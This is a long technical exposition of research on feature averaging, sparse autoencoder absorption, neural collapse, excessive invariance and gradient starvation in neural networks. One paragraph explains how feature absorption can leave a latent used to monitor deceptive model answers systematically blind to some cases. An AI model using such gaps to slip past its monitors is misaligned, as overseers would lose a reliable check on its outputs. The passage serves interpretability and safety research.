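Subgroups can affect robustness even when a task needs only the parent feature, as Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Feature Averaging*. In their setting, a network trained on a coarse label learns neurons that respond to the average of a class's subgroups, even though neurons that respond to one subgroup each would be much harder to fool.

Consider one class with k = 25 subgroups, whose centres e₁, e₂, … e₂₅ have length one and are at right angles to each other. A neuron that averages has weights proportional to their sum:

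w = e₁ + e₂ + … + e₂₅

An input at the centre of any subgroup has a score of 1 (for subgroup 1, w·e₁ = 1), so the neuron works well on ordinary inputs. Suppose an attacker pushes the input a distance t against w. Since w has length √25 = 5, the score falls by 5t and reaches zero at t = 0.2. With k subgroups, the push needed is 1/√k. The push of 0.2 lowers the input's component along each of the 25 centres by only 0.04, but the neuron adds up all 25 changes. If the other class also has 25 subgroups and its own averaging neuron, the attacker can raise that neuron's score at the same time, and a push of about 0.14 is enough.

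If each neuron instead responds to one centre and activates only above 0.5, the push of 0.04 along each centre leaves the right neuron active and the others inactive. To cancel the score, the attacker has to reduce the component along e₁ from 1 to 0.5, which takes a push of 0.5.

Like the interference attack on overlapping features, the averaging attack adds up many small effects. But here the subgroup directions don't overlap, and the space has ample room for all of them. The neuron's weights mix the subgroups. As with Nakkiran's black and white images, the network is brittle without superposition.

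Gradient descent finds the averaging solution because of what the label leaves out. Each training step adds to a neuron's weights some of the examples from its own class that activate it. A two-class label treats all subgroups of a class alike, so the weights end up containing nearly equal amounts of every centre. Li and colleagues prove this under the following assumptions:

- The data form k clusters in d dimensions, divided fairly evenly between two classes. The cluster centres are exactly perpendicular and all have length √d, and each example is a centre plus random Gaussian noise.
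- The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and their number is proportional to k. Training changes only this layer, because the output weights are fixed.
- The initial weights and the learning rate are very small.
- The dimension d is at least of the order of k¹⁰, and the number of examples is at least of the order of k⁷.

Under these conditions, the trained network classifies almost every clean input correctly, but adversarial perturbations of order √(d/k) reduce its accuracy to close to zero. These perturbations are about 1/√k times the length of a centre, as in the example above. The random noise in each input is about as long as the centre, so the network tolerates random changes about √k times longer than the adversarial change that makes it misclassify.

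A second theorem covers the same setup with only the training labels changed. The network learns to predict which of the k clusters an example belongs to, then sums the predicted probabilities of the clusters in each class to give the two-class answer. Gradient descent then aligns each neuron with a single cluster centre, and the two-class answer withstands perturbations of order √d. No classifier could improve on this by more than a constant factor, because the centres are only √(2d) apart.

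Finer labels alone do not guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues construct a network in which the neuron for each cluster responds to its own centre plus the sum of all the centres in its class. It fits the fine labels almost perfectly but is still brittle. The robustness therefore comes from both the fine labels and the solution that gradient descent finds.

Taken literally and ignoring constants, the requirement on d would mean about ten billion dimensions for ten clusters, but the effect also appears with far fewer. With 10 clusters in 3,072 dimensions, Li and colleagues found neurons that averaged the clusters after training on two-class labels, and separate neurons for the clusters after training on ten-class labels. They found the same contrast when they merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five and retrained the last two layers of a ResNet-18. They also trained whole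 ResNet-18 networks on the merged CIFAR-10 classes and on odd and even handwritten digits. On these two-class tasks, networks trained with ten labels were more accurate under PGD attacks than networks trained with two.

The subgroups that share a label in these tasks have little else in common, which limits how far the result generalizes. The centres in the theorem have no shared part, and neither the odd digits nor an arbitrary five of the CIFAR-10 classes look alike. Nested features in the sense of Park and colleagues share a parent direction. Suppose the 25 subgroups are siblings of the form p + 0.5r, where p is the parent direction and r is each sibling's own residual, and inputs from the other class do not contain p. A neuron that sums the 25 siblings has a weight of 25 along p and only 0.5 along each residual. Cancelling its score takes a push of about 1.0 instead of 0.2, because the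 attacker has to remove the parent feature. Averaging is therefore most dangerous when a label groups things that have little in common, or when an attacker can easily erase what they do have in common. Real categories probably lie between these extremes.

### Latents that skip some of their cases

The remaining problems arise when researchers use an SAE to interpret a network. One is the earlier case in which a "dog" latent also represents "animal" and the "animal" latent stays inactive. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*.

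The main example comes from an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One latent activates on most tokens that start with the letter S, but not on "short". Another latent, which activates on variants of the word "short", activates there instead. Its direction contains a small part of the "starts with S" direction, and the latent activates strongly enough to add about the usual amount of that direction.

To see why training favours this, suppose the parent feature f₁ and the child feature f₂ are perpendicular unit vectors, and the sparsity penalty is proportional to the total activation of the latents. The table compares two ways of representing the inputs.

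| Input | One latent per feature | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ (parent only) | parent latent at 1 | parent latent at 1 |
| f₁ + f₂ (parent and child) | parent latent at 1, child latent at 1 | child latent at 1, with direction f₁ + f₂ |
| Total activation when the child is present | 2 | 1 |

Both columns rebuild every input exactly, so the reconstruction error gives the SAE no reason to prefer the faithful version. Chanin and colleagues prove that the penalty falls steadily as absorption increases. If δ runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), the average total activation is

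P(both)·(2 − δ) + P(parent only)

Suppose 5% of inputs contain both features and another 20% contain only the parent. The average total activation of the two latents falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with complete absorption. Many SAEs keep every latent's direction at length one, so the child latent would have to activate at √2 instead of 1. The average would then be about 0.27, which is still an improvement on 0.30.

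Chanin and colleagues also trained an SAE on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), the SAE absorbed the parent into the child, although nothing else about the features had changed. When the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, absorption was partial, and the parent latent activated at 0.67 with the child present and at 1.00 without it.

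Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE the team tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The tests covered only which letter a word starts with, a feature whose correct value is always known. The measured rates are probably too low, because the team counted a case only if the parent latent was completely inactive and one other latent clearly replaced it.

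The gap is a serious problem when people use a latent as a monitor. Suppose a latent appears to detect deceptive answers, and the SAE also has a latent for false claims about prices. The general latent may be inactive on those claims. Its errors would then be systematic, so collecting more examples of the same kind would not average them out. Researchers often judge a latent by the inputs that activate it most strongly, which can reveal false alarms but not cases where the latent should have activated and didn't.

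The proof shows that absorption lowers the SAE's loss, but not that training will produce it. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 SAEs on artificial data with 256 known features in 64 dimensions, varying the proportion of nested pairs. None of the SAEs merged a parent with its child, but none recovered all the features either. They rebuilt the data almost perfectly, but their latents mostly pointed away from the true features, and 10 to 28 times as many were active as there should have been. Nesting made almost no difference. Another 3,300 SAEs trained with a more common optimiser gave the same result.

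Overlap between features may explain the difference from the four-feature test. Plascencia's features were in superposition, with about eight active at once when none were nested, while those of Chanin and colleagues were perpendicular. Plascencia also used the simplest type of SAE and defined merging strictly. The result shows that the simple proof cannot predict when absorption will occur, but it doesn't cast doubt on the absorption observed in language models.

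### Dictionaries that keep only the parent

An SAE can also fail in the opposite direction, by representing several child features with one parent latent. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) call this absorption too in *HiPACE*, but it is a different error because the SAE loses the details that distinguish the children, while in the "short" example it loses no information.

Their model uses the same geometry as above, where each child is p + αr. Suppose k children of one parent are active at once, so that the representation is kp plus the k residuals, each of size α. Each active latent costs λ, and the SAE can choose between two strategies:

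- With one latent per child, it rebuilds the input exactly at a cost of kλ.
- With a single parent latent at strength k, it pays only λ for sparsity but misses every residual, which adds a squared error of kα².

The parent latent is cheaper when λ + kα² is less than kλ, that is, when λ exceeds

λ_c = α²k/(k − 1)

For residuals of size 0.5 and three active children, the threshold is 0.25 × 3/2 = 0.375. Smaller residuals lower it, so the most similar siblings are the first to lose their own latents as the penalty per active latent rises. With only one active child, the parent latent never gives a lower loss, because both strategies use one latent and only the child's own latent avoids the error.

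Zhang and colleagues tested the formula on artificial data in 30 settings, and the switch always came within 15% of the predicted point. That test compared the two strategies directly, without training an SAE, so it mainly confirms the calculation. They also ran a harder test in 16 settings, using trained SAEs with a fixed number of active latents. In 12 of them, the switch came within one active latent of the prediction. In the other four, which all had families of 16 children, the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for individual residuals, a mixture the formula doesn't include.

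The evidence from a real language model is mixed. Zhang and colleagues predicted that word families in Pythia-160m with a higher estimated threshold would collapse less, with a correlation of −0.6 or stronger. They found +0.41 instead, and traced much of the problem to a measure that depended on family size. They then developed another measure, which compares how closely the SAE's directions match the parent and the children, and settled its definition before testing it on new families. The correlations were −0.605 in one layer and −0.914 in another, and randomly assembled families did not reproduce them. This is reasonable evidence that SAEs reflect family structure, but weaker evidence for the threshold itself, because the estimate replaces the number of active children with family size and the result comes from one small model.

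### Is the network or the dictionary at fault?

Confused siblings and averaging neurons are faults in the network and can change its predictions. Absorption and collapse are faults in the SAE's dictionary, so they can occur even when the network represents every feature perfectly. They affect what a researcher sees, but not how the network behaves.

Chanin and colleagues used two tests to separate the two possibilities for "short". A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's activations with correct labels, detected that "short" starts with S, so the activations contained this information. In the second test, they removed the "short" latent's contribution, and the model's preference for the correct letter fell sharply. When they first took the "starts with S" part out of that latent, removing the rest had no significant effect. The network was therefore using the information,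 which the SAE had assigned to an unexpected latent.

A failed probe is harder to interpret, because the network may represent the information in a form the probe can't pick out. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, prove that a single ReLU latent can separate a concept from everything else only if a flat boundary can. Suppose a network represents the size of a dog along one line. A single threshold can pick out small dogs or large dogs, but not medium-sized ones. Two latents can pick out medium-sized dogs if one activates above the lower limit, the other activates below the upper limit, and both must be active. But no set of latents that must all be active can pick out both small and large dogs without medium-sized ones, because any set that accepts both ends of the line also accepts the middle. A larger dictionary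 does not remove this limit.

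## What information does training for one objective throw away?

Sometimes the problem lies in the network rather than the sparse autoencoder (SAE). The network may fail to represent a feature, or may represent it without using it in its decisions. The training loss is one possible cause. A classifier's usual loss depends only on how well the network predicts the label, so two networks can have the same loss even if one keeps far more information about its inputs.

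### What a label-prediction loss rewards

The entropy H(Y) of a label Y is the uncertainty about it, measured in bits. A choice among eight equally likely options has an entropy of 3 bits. The mutual information between the label and a representation Z is the part of that uncertainty that Z removes:

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

The standard loss, cross-entropy, is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. It cannot be lower than H(Y | Z), the uncertainty that remains once Z is given. Therefore

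I(Y; Z) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy

The data fix the label entropy H(Y), so lowering the cross-entropy raises a lower bound on the representation's information about the label. When the loss reaches zero, the representation contains all the information about the label, and encoding other facts about the input can't lower the loss further. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute much of what classifiers ignore to this objective.

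The same reasoning applies to two cues, A and B, that both predict the label. Their joint information is

I(Y; A, B) = I(Y; A) + I(Y; B | A)

Suppose every lorry in a training set is red and nothing else is. Colour then determines whether a picture shows a lorry, so shape adds no further information and the last term is zero, even though shape alone would also identify every lorry. A network may still learn shape, for example because using both cues makes it confident sooner. But it can reach the lowest possible loss using colour alone, and if it does, it will misclassify blue lorries.

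A representation Z of an input X is sufficient for a label Y if knowing X as well as Z would not improve the prediction of Y, so that I(Y; Z) = I(Y; X). A sufficient representation is minimal if no other sufficient representation contains less information about the input. A minimal representation does not distinguish between inputs that have the same label probabilities. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) applies the idea of sufficiency to language models, where the target is the next token.

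In this example, there are eight equally likely kinds of object, four of them animals and four vehicles. Each object is labeled only "animal" or "vehicle". The table, calculated for this reference, compares three representations that are all sufficient for this label.

| What the representation distinguishes | Information about the kind | Best accuracy, animal or vehicle | Best accuracy, naming the kind |
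|---|---|---|---|
| All eight kinds | 3 bits | 100% | 100% |
| Each animal, but only "vehicle" for the rest | 2 bits | 100% | 62.5% |
| Only "animal" or "vehicle" | 1 bit | 100% | 25% |

The last representation is minimal. It is the same for all four animals, so any readout must give them all the same answer, which is right for one in four. Enlarging the readout or training it on more data would not help, because the representation no longer contains the 2 bits needed to tell the animals apart.

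All three representations allow a loss of zero, so cross-entropy alone gives no reason to prefer the minimal one. A different objective, the information bottleneck, does. As Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, set it out, it minimises

I(X; Z) − β·I(Y; Z)

where β sets how much the information about the label counts. The first term is an explicit cost for keeping information about the input, and ordinary training has no such term. Real networks therefore need not come close to the minimum, and how much they keep is a question for experiments.

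### Different images with identical class scores

Jacobsen and colleagues built invertible networks to see what information a classifier's decision leaves out. Such a network turns an image into a list of as many numbers as the image contains, and can rebuild the image exactly from that list. If there are C classes, the first C numbers are the class scores. The remaining numbers, which the team called nuisance variables, have no effect on the decision.

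This design makes an unusual attack possible. Take the class scores from image A and the remaining numbers from image B, then run the network backwards:

new image = F⁻¹(scores of A, remaining numbers of B)

On MNIST digits and on ImageNet, the new image looked like B but had exactly the class scores of A. An ImageNet picture could show a different object while all 1,000 class probabilities stayed the same. The invertible network was otherwise an ordinary classifier, with a top-1 error of 29.5% on ImageNet, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18 and 24.7% for ResNet-50. A standard ResNet-152 failed in the same way when images were adjusted until their scores approximately matched those of another image.

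Some images must share the same 1,000 scores, since an image contains many more than 1,000 numbers. Surprisingly, these include recognisable pictures of other classes. But the attack puts no limit on the size of the change, so it provides little evidence about small perturbations. The images it produces may also be unlike any in the data, because natural images need not contain every combination of scores and remaining numbers.

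These networks still contained the information. Jacobsen and colleagues trained a second classifier on the nuisance variables of the MNIST network, and its error rate was 0.34%, compared with 0.39% for the class scores. The nuisance variables identified the digit about as well as the scores did, but the network did not use them to classify it. They added almost nothing about the label once the scores were known, so cross-entropy did not reward using them.

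### Penalising the unused information

Jacobsen and colleagues then changed the loss. The main network learned to predict the label from the scores, while a second classifier learned to predict it from the nuisance variables. The main network also learned to make the second classifier fail, which should force everything relevant to the label into the scores. They added another term to keep training stable and encourage independence between the scores and the nuisance variables.

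They also proved a guarantee. Suppose the nuisance variables hold no information about the label on the training data, and a change in the data doesn't give them any. If the two parts also never reveal more together than separately, the scores contain all the information about the label that the changed inputs still provide. (The theorem as printed refers to the information in the original inputs, but the proof establishes it for the changed ones.)

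In the MNIST network, the new loss left the test error almost unchanged, at 0.38%, and raised the second classifier's error from 0.34% to 27.70%. Swapping the nuisance variables now changed a digit's style but not which digit it was. The team concluded that the loss had removed most of the label information from the nuisance variables, but the second classifier still chose correctly among ten classes 72% of the time. By Fano's inequality, which relates error rates to information, at least 1.6 of the label's 3.3 bits must remain. The guarantee's first condition therefore did not hold, although the attack had become much less effective.

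Another test resembles the red lorry example. In one training set, each digit image contained an extra pixel whose position indicated the class. In another, the background texture indicated the class. The test images for the first set had no such pixel, and those for the second had textures unrelated to the digit.

| Network and loss | Test error, pixel removed | Test error, textures shuffled |
|---|---|---|
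| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.80% | 87.83% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.09% | 73.71% |
| Invertible network, altered loss | 34.73% | 59.99% |

All the networks had a training error of about half a percent or less. Removing a single pixel caused the ResNet to misclassify almost three quarters of the test images, compared with the 90% error expected from guessing. The paper's reported improvement of up to 38 percentage points from the altered loss is measured against the ResNet. Between the two invertible networks, the altered loss reduced the error by 22 points in the pixel test and 14 in the texture test, but it didn't solve either test.

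### When a defence makes a network ignore real changes

Defences against small perturbations rely on the assumption that no change within the limit ε alters the right answer. Tramèr and colleagues define ε* as the size of the smallest change that does alter the right answer for a given image. If ε is larger than ε*, a network that gives the same answer everywhere within ε of that image must be wrong about some of the images in that range. If ε is smaller than ε*, changes slightly larger than ε can still fool the network without altering the right answer.

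No single size limit suits every change. In one of their ImageNet examples, a change with an L2 size of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is barely visible. A distance measure that always agreed with human labels would solve the problem, but they prove that finding one is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

To measure the effect, the team created images that people would label differently from the original. For each of 100 MNIST test digits, their program searched for the closest training image of another class, allowing slight shifts and rotations, and altered the test digit within a fixed limit to bring it closer to that image. One researcher also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of original and altered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

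The program succeeded on 21% of digits at an L-infinity limit of 0.3 and on 37% at 0.4, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Editing by hand succeeded on 88% at 0.4. The table shows how often different classifiers agreed with people on images whose label had changed.

| Classifier | Unaltered digits | Altered, limit 0.3 | Altered, limit 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training at 0.3 | 99% | 0% | 16% |
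| ABS | 99% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 99% | 0% | 8% |

Every defended network did worse than the undefended one, which itself did badly. The samples are small, and the adversarially trained network was never meant to withstand changes of 0.4. But in a separate series of networks, training against larger perturbations also steadily lowered agreement with people. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, Jacobsen (2019), *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, also found defended networks more vulnerable to such changes than undefended ones.

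A mathematical guarantee of robustness doesn't prevent the problem. One defence came with a proof that it kept at least 87% accuracy under any change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 altered images, it gave the original test label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about the same as guessing. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label stays right after the change.

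Training against changes smaller than 0.1 also made networks worse on the altered images, even though changes that small rarely turn one digit into another. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to overly robust features, patterns that predict the label in the dataset and survive large perturbations but do not define the class. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps predict the digit 8 but does not define it.

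In a simplified version of their theoretical example, the true class is the sign of a number x₁, which is always +0.5 or −0.5. A second number, x₂, is +1 or −1 and has the same sign as x₁ in nearly all the training data. An attacker who can change each number by 0.6 can reverse the sign of x₁, and with it the true class, but cannot reverse the sign of x₂. Training against this attacker therefore favours x₂. The resulting network has high robust accuracy but ignores x₁, which alone determines the true class.

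When two cues both predict the label on ordinary data, the label alone doesn't determine which one a network should use. Cross-entropy leaves the choice open, but adversarial training favours the cue that is harder to change. Elimadi's toy networks dropped every weak feature under adversarial training. Dropping weak features makes a network less sensitive to small changes, but it can remove information that a later inference needs.

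The conflict depends on the size of ε and on the data. Changes within the usual limit for CIFAR-10, 8/255, seldom alter what a picture shows, but some defences are designed for 32/255, which can be enough to turn one class into another. When Tramèr and colleagues also shifted and rotated the training digits at random, the defended networks' labels matched people's more often, though still less often than an undefended network's did.

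Adversarial training can also reduce one form of excessive invariance. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that it is hard to find images of different classes to which a robust network, unlike an ordinary one, gives nearly the same scores. Jacobsen and colleagues had exploited this weakness of ordinary networks, with no limit on how much they changed an image. A network can thus respond more faithfully to large changes overall and still give the wrong answer to small but meaningful ones.

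### How far representations shrink towards the label

Many classifiers keep training after they stop making errors on the training images. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, followed three network architectures through this phase on seven datasets. The last-layer representations of all training images in a class moved towards a single point, the class average. Measured from their common centre, the class averages became equal in length and equally spaced in angle, with a cosine of −1/(C − 1) between any two of the C averages. The last layer's weights lined up with these averages, so the network in effect chose the class whose average was nearest.

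If this neural collapse were complete, a representation would reveal only the class. In the example of eight kinds, the four animals would share one point, leaving the 1-bit representation. Papyan and colleagues found that test accuracy and adversarial robustness improved as collapse progressed, so it seems harmless or even helpful for the training task. But they measured collapse on training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not collapse in the same way on test images, and that in several settings more collapse in training was associated with worse results on test images and on new tasks.

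Collapse is not fully complete, even on training images. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five arbitrary pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels. The representations first formed ten clusters and later collapsed into five, but each of the five still contained two smaller clusters, one per original class, even after 1,000 passes through the data.

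Yang and colleagues then split each cluster in two without using the original labels and trained a linear classifier on the result. The classifier identified the ten original classes with over 93% accuracy on test images, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. A minimal representation would have allowed at most 50%. This is strong evidence that gradient descent can leave information in place even when the loss does not reward it.

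The surviving differences are small compared with the distances between the five trained classes. In the earlier model of siblings as p + αr, collapse makes α small but not zero. An attacker may therefore be able to easily disturb information that survives collapse, even if it is easy to read on ordinary inputs, though the study did not test attacks.

### Better on the training task, worse on others

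Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, compared nine losses and related training methods by training eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each. They measured class separation as

R² = 1 − (average distance within classes / average distance overall)

where distance is one minus the cosine similarity between two images' representations. R² approaches 1 as classes collapse to points. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its last hidden layer for each of eight other datasets. The table shows four of the losses, with identifying car models as the new task.

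| Training loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation R² | Cars, frozen network | Cars, whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.35 | 60.3% | 91.3% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.42 | 54.8% | 91.2% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.64 | 36.7% | 91.3% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.85 | 15.3% | 91.4% |

Networks trained with squared error match those trained with ordinary cross-entropy on ImageNet, but their frozen features are only a quarter as accurate on cars. Across all nine losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average accuracy on the new datasets was −0.93. The losses differ in other ways too, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied only the temperature of the cosine softmax loss. Raising it from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6% but increased class separation (R²) from 0.56 to 0.77, and accuracy on cars fell from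 45.1% to 25.7%. This makes it much more likely that the separation itself, or something closely tied to it, causes the drop in accuracy.

Whether the separation is harmful depends on the new task. The differences were small on a dataset of cat and dog breeds, where 25 of the 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes. Training for a label keeps the information that identifies that label, so it does little harm on a new task that needs the same distinctions.

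The last column shows how much retraining can repair. Networks trained with different losses had similar representations in all but the last few layers, which change a great deal during retraining. The earlier layers may therefore still have contained the details about cars, but the networks could also have relearned them from the new labels. The study covered only classifiers of moderate size, and Kornblith and colleagues note that larger datasets with richer labels might reduce the trade-off.

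Collapse can also help a network detect unfamiliar images. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) compares two layers of one network trained on 100 classes. The more collapsed layer had an average error of 84.4% when used to classify eight other datasets, compared with 57.4% for the less collapsed one. But it was better at detecting that an image came from outside the training data, with an error of 69.5% compared with 90.6%. Unfamiliar images are presumably easier to detect when familiar ones lie in tight clusters.

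### What current pretraining keeps

Most large image models now learn without class labels, but their objectives still favour some information over the rest. *Conditional Predictive Sufficient Statistics for Visual Representation Learning* (2026) describes a goal shared by methods that predict hidden parts of a scene. The network should keep whatever the rest of the scene depends on and drop what no further observation could confirm. This is a much broader target than a class label.

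*DINOv3* (2025) trains a family of self-supervised image models with one loss for the whole image and another for small patches. During long training, the whole-image loss came to dominate. The models kept improving at recognising whole images, but their patch representations lost local detail needed for tasks such as outlining objects. The remedy, Gram anchoring, penalises the network if the similarity between any two patches drifts from its value in an earlier version of the model. It improved results on such tasks within 10,000 training steps. *HERO* (2026), a model for images of tumour tissue, uses the same remedy, with a reference version saved before the decline began.

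Gram anchoring does not restore all local information. In *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026), a variant of it helped a medium-sized model match the same point across two views of a scene but did little to improve recovery of the patches' appearance. In a larger model, it improved appearance recovery in deep layers but did not consistently help with matching. The penalty preserves relations between patches within one view, which guarantees neither matching across views nor appearance recovery.

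Contrastive training, which teaches models such as CLIP to match images with their captions, has a similar bias. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *Fine-grained CLIP fine-tuning with self-annotated region alignment*, attribute CLIP's weak local features to captions that describe the whole image. However, *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) found that contrastive training helps models tell similar categories apart, while enlarging the image encoder or its training data alone helps little. The two findings are compatible because a caption may name an object's exact category without describing each part of the picture.

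A network's best features for other tasks can also be in layers before the output. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports that contrastive training alone produced middle layers with excellent features for detecting objects, tracking them and estimating depth. As in Kornblith and colleagues' classifiers, the last layers seem to be the most specialised for the training objective.

Training a language model to predict every next token in a huge variety of text rewards it for keeping far more information than training on class labels does. Conklin and colleagues estimated the information in the OLMo2 models' representations during training. In the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, the representations first gained information about the output and then slowly lost information about the input, approaching the best possible trade-off between the two. The 1-billion-parameter model never completed the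 second stage. Across 47 models, those closer to the ideal trade-off scored higher on six benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.52.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that a standard language model almost certainly gives every possible prompt a different final representation, both before and after training. In principle, then, these models lose no information about the prompt. The paper also reports billions of comparisons in six models, which found no two prompts with the same representation. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic and smooth activation functions, so it does not cover image classifiers that use ReLUs.

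The two results use different standards. Nikolaou and colleagues count any difference between two representations, however small. Conklin and colleagues' estimate treats representations that point in nearly the same direction as nearly the same, and it identifies the input only by runs of up to four tokens. A model can therefore preserve every distinction while making many of them too small to affect the estimate, much as Yang and colleagues' classifier did with its merged classes. According to *NITP* (2026), training permits this because next-token loss constrains a representation mainly along the direction of the correct token, so very different representations can give equally good predictions.

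When a model answers a single question, most of the information loss can happen at the final step. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed three vision-language models scenes of coloured blocks and asked whether a certain object was present. They trained linear probes to recover other facts about the scene from the models' internal activations or from their scores for possible answers. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B.

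| Source of information | Colour of the object | Shape of the object | Average error in counting other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best internal layer | 85% | 100% | 0.60 |
| About 200 highest token scores | 85% | 100% | 0.99 |
| Two highest token scores ("yes" and "no") | 14% | 37% | 1.78 |
| Baseline | 12% | 33% | 2.00 |

The two scores that determine the answer contain almost no other information about the scene, much like the 1-bit representation of animals and vehicles. But the internal layers still contain the colour, the shape and a fair estimate of the number of other objects, including facts that weren't in the question.

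## Is the missing information lost or only unused?

A network can contain the right information and still give a wrong answer, as the vision-language models above did when they kept facts about a scene that their answers did not reflect. Suppose the network trained on red lorries calls a blue one a car. Its representation may contain nothing about shape, or it may contain the shape while the last layer relies on colour. Or the network may recognise shape through separate mechanisms, such as one for lorries seen from the side and another for lorries seen from the front, so that correcting one does not correct the other.

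### What a probe can and cannot show

To check whether a network represents shape, researchers can freeze its weights and train a linear probe on its activations. The training images must include lorries of many colours and red objects other than lorries, or the probe can get every answer right from colour alone. If the probe then recognises shapes in new images, the representation contains shape. If it fails, shape may be absent, or it may be present in a form that no flat boundary can separate, just as no flat boundary separates medium-sized dogs from small and large ones. A more powerful probe might find it, but such a probe can also compute shape from cruder information, so its success is weaker evidence that the network itself represents shape.

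A successful linear probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Suppose a representation consists of one number for colour and one for shape, and the last layer gives colour a weight of 1 and shape a weight of 0. A probe that reads only the shape number will always get the shape right, yet changing that number never changes the network's answer. In a real case, the nuisance variables studied by Jacobsen and colleagues were enough to identify digits almost perfectly but had no effect on the decision. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) therefore separates the claim that a linear feature forms from the claim that the network uses it. Testing the second claim requires changing the feature inside the network and checking whether the output changes.

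| Fault | Linear probe for shape | Effect of changing shape inside the network | What a new last layer can repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape is missing | fails | none, since there is nothing to change | nothing |
| Shape is present but unused | succeeds | little or none | most errors |
| Shape is scattered | may succeed only for the views in its training data | changes the answer for some views only | perhaps only the views in its training data |

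### How one cue starves another

Gradient starvation is one way for a network to end up with an unused or missing cue. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which described frequent features slowing the learning of rare ones. The cause is the shape of the loss. Let y be +1 for a lorry and −1 for anything else, and let the network's score be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is the colour cue and x₂ the shape cue. The margin m is y times the score, so it is positive when the answer is right. The cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), and one training step on an example changes the weight on shape by an amount proportional to

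y·x₂ / (1 + e^m)

The fraction 1/(1 + e^m) shrinks quickly as the margin grows:

| Margin | Probability given to the correct class | Size of the push, 1/(1 + e^m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.12 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 |

At a margin of 4, the example changes every weight about 28 times less than it did at the start, whichever cue produced the margin. If colour alone has brought an example to 4, the network will learn almost nothing more about shape from it.

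In an example calculated for this reference, the colour cue is three times as strong as the shape cue, so x₁ = 3y and x₂ = y, and both weights start at zero. Each training step changes w₁ three times as much as w₂. Because x₁ is also three times as large as x₂, colour contributes nine times as much to the margin as shape. When the margin reaches 4, colour contributes 3.6 and shape 0.4. If the network had trained on shape alone, shape would eventually have contributed the full 4. A blue lorry now has a margin of −3.6 + 0.4 = −3.2, so the network confidently gives the wrong answer. Longer training increases both contributions but keeps the ratio at nine to one.

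In this example, the shape cue already exists and the last layer underuses it. In a deep network, earlier layers must first learn to detect shape, and their gradients contain the same shrinking fraction. Starvation can therefore also prevent the shape detector from forming, in which case the information is missing.

A few exceptions in the training data make a large difference. A blue lorry with a margin of −3.2 pushes with a strength of 0.96, over 50 times that of a red one. If one example in 20 were like this, they would supply about three quarters of the total push towards shape.

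*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) proves a version of this effect. When two features are weakly coupled and the first is stronger, making the first even stronger lowers the trained network's response to the second. The proof assumes a two-class problem and a very wide network whose output is nearly linear in its weights. Its "features" are the main directions in which the output depends on the weights, and they need not correspond to properties like colour or shape.

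They also trained a small network on two interlocking crescents of points. When a slight shift let a straight line separate the crescents, the network learned to tell them apart along only one axis, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser did not help. A boundary that close makes small attacks possible, and ignoring the other axis is a form of excessive invariance, so starvation could contribute to both kinds of failure.

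Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the square of the network's output. In their linear model, the penalised loss is lowest when every training example has the same margin. If colour gives some examples a larger margin than others, the network has to use other features to even out the margins. By the same reasoning, the penalty cannot help when colour is equally strong in every example.

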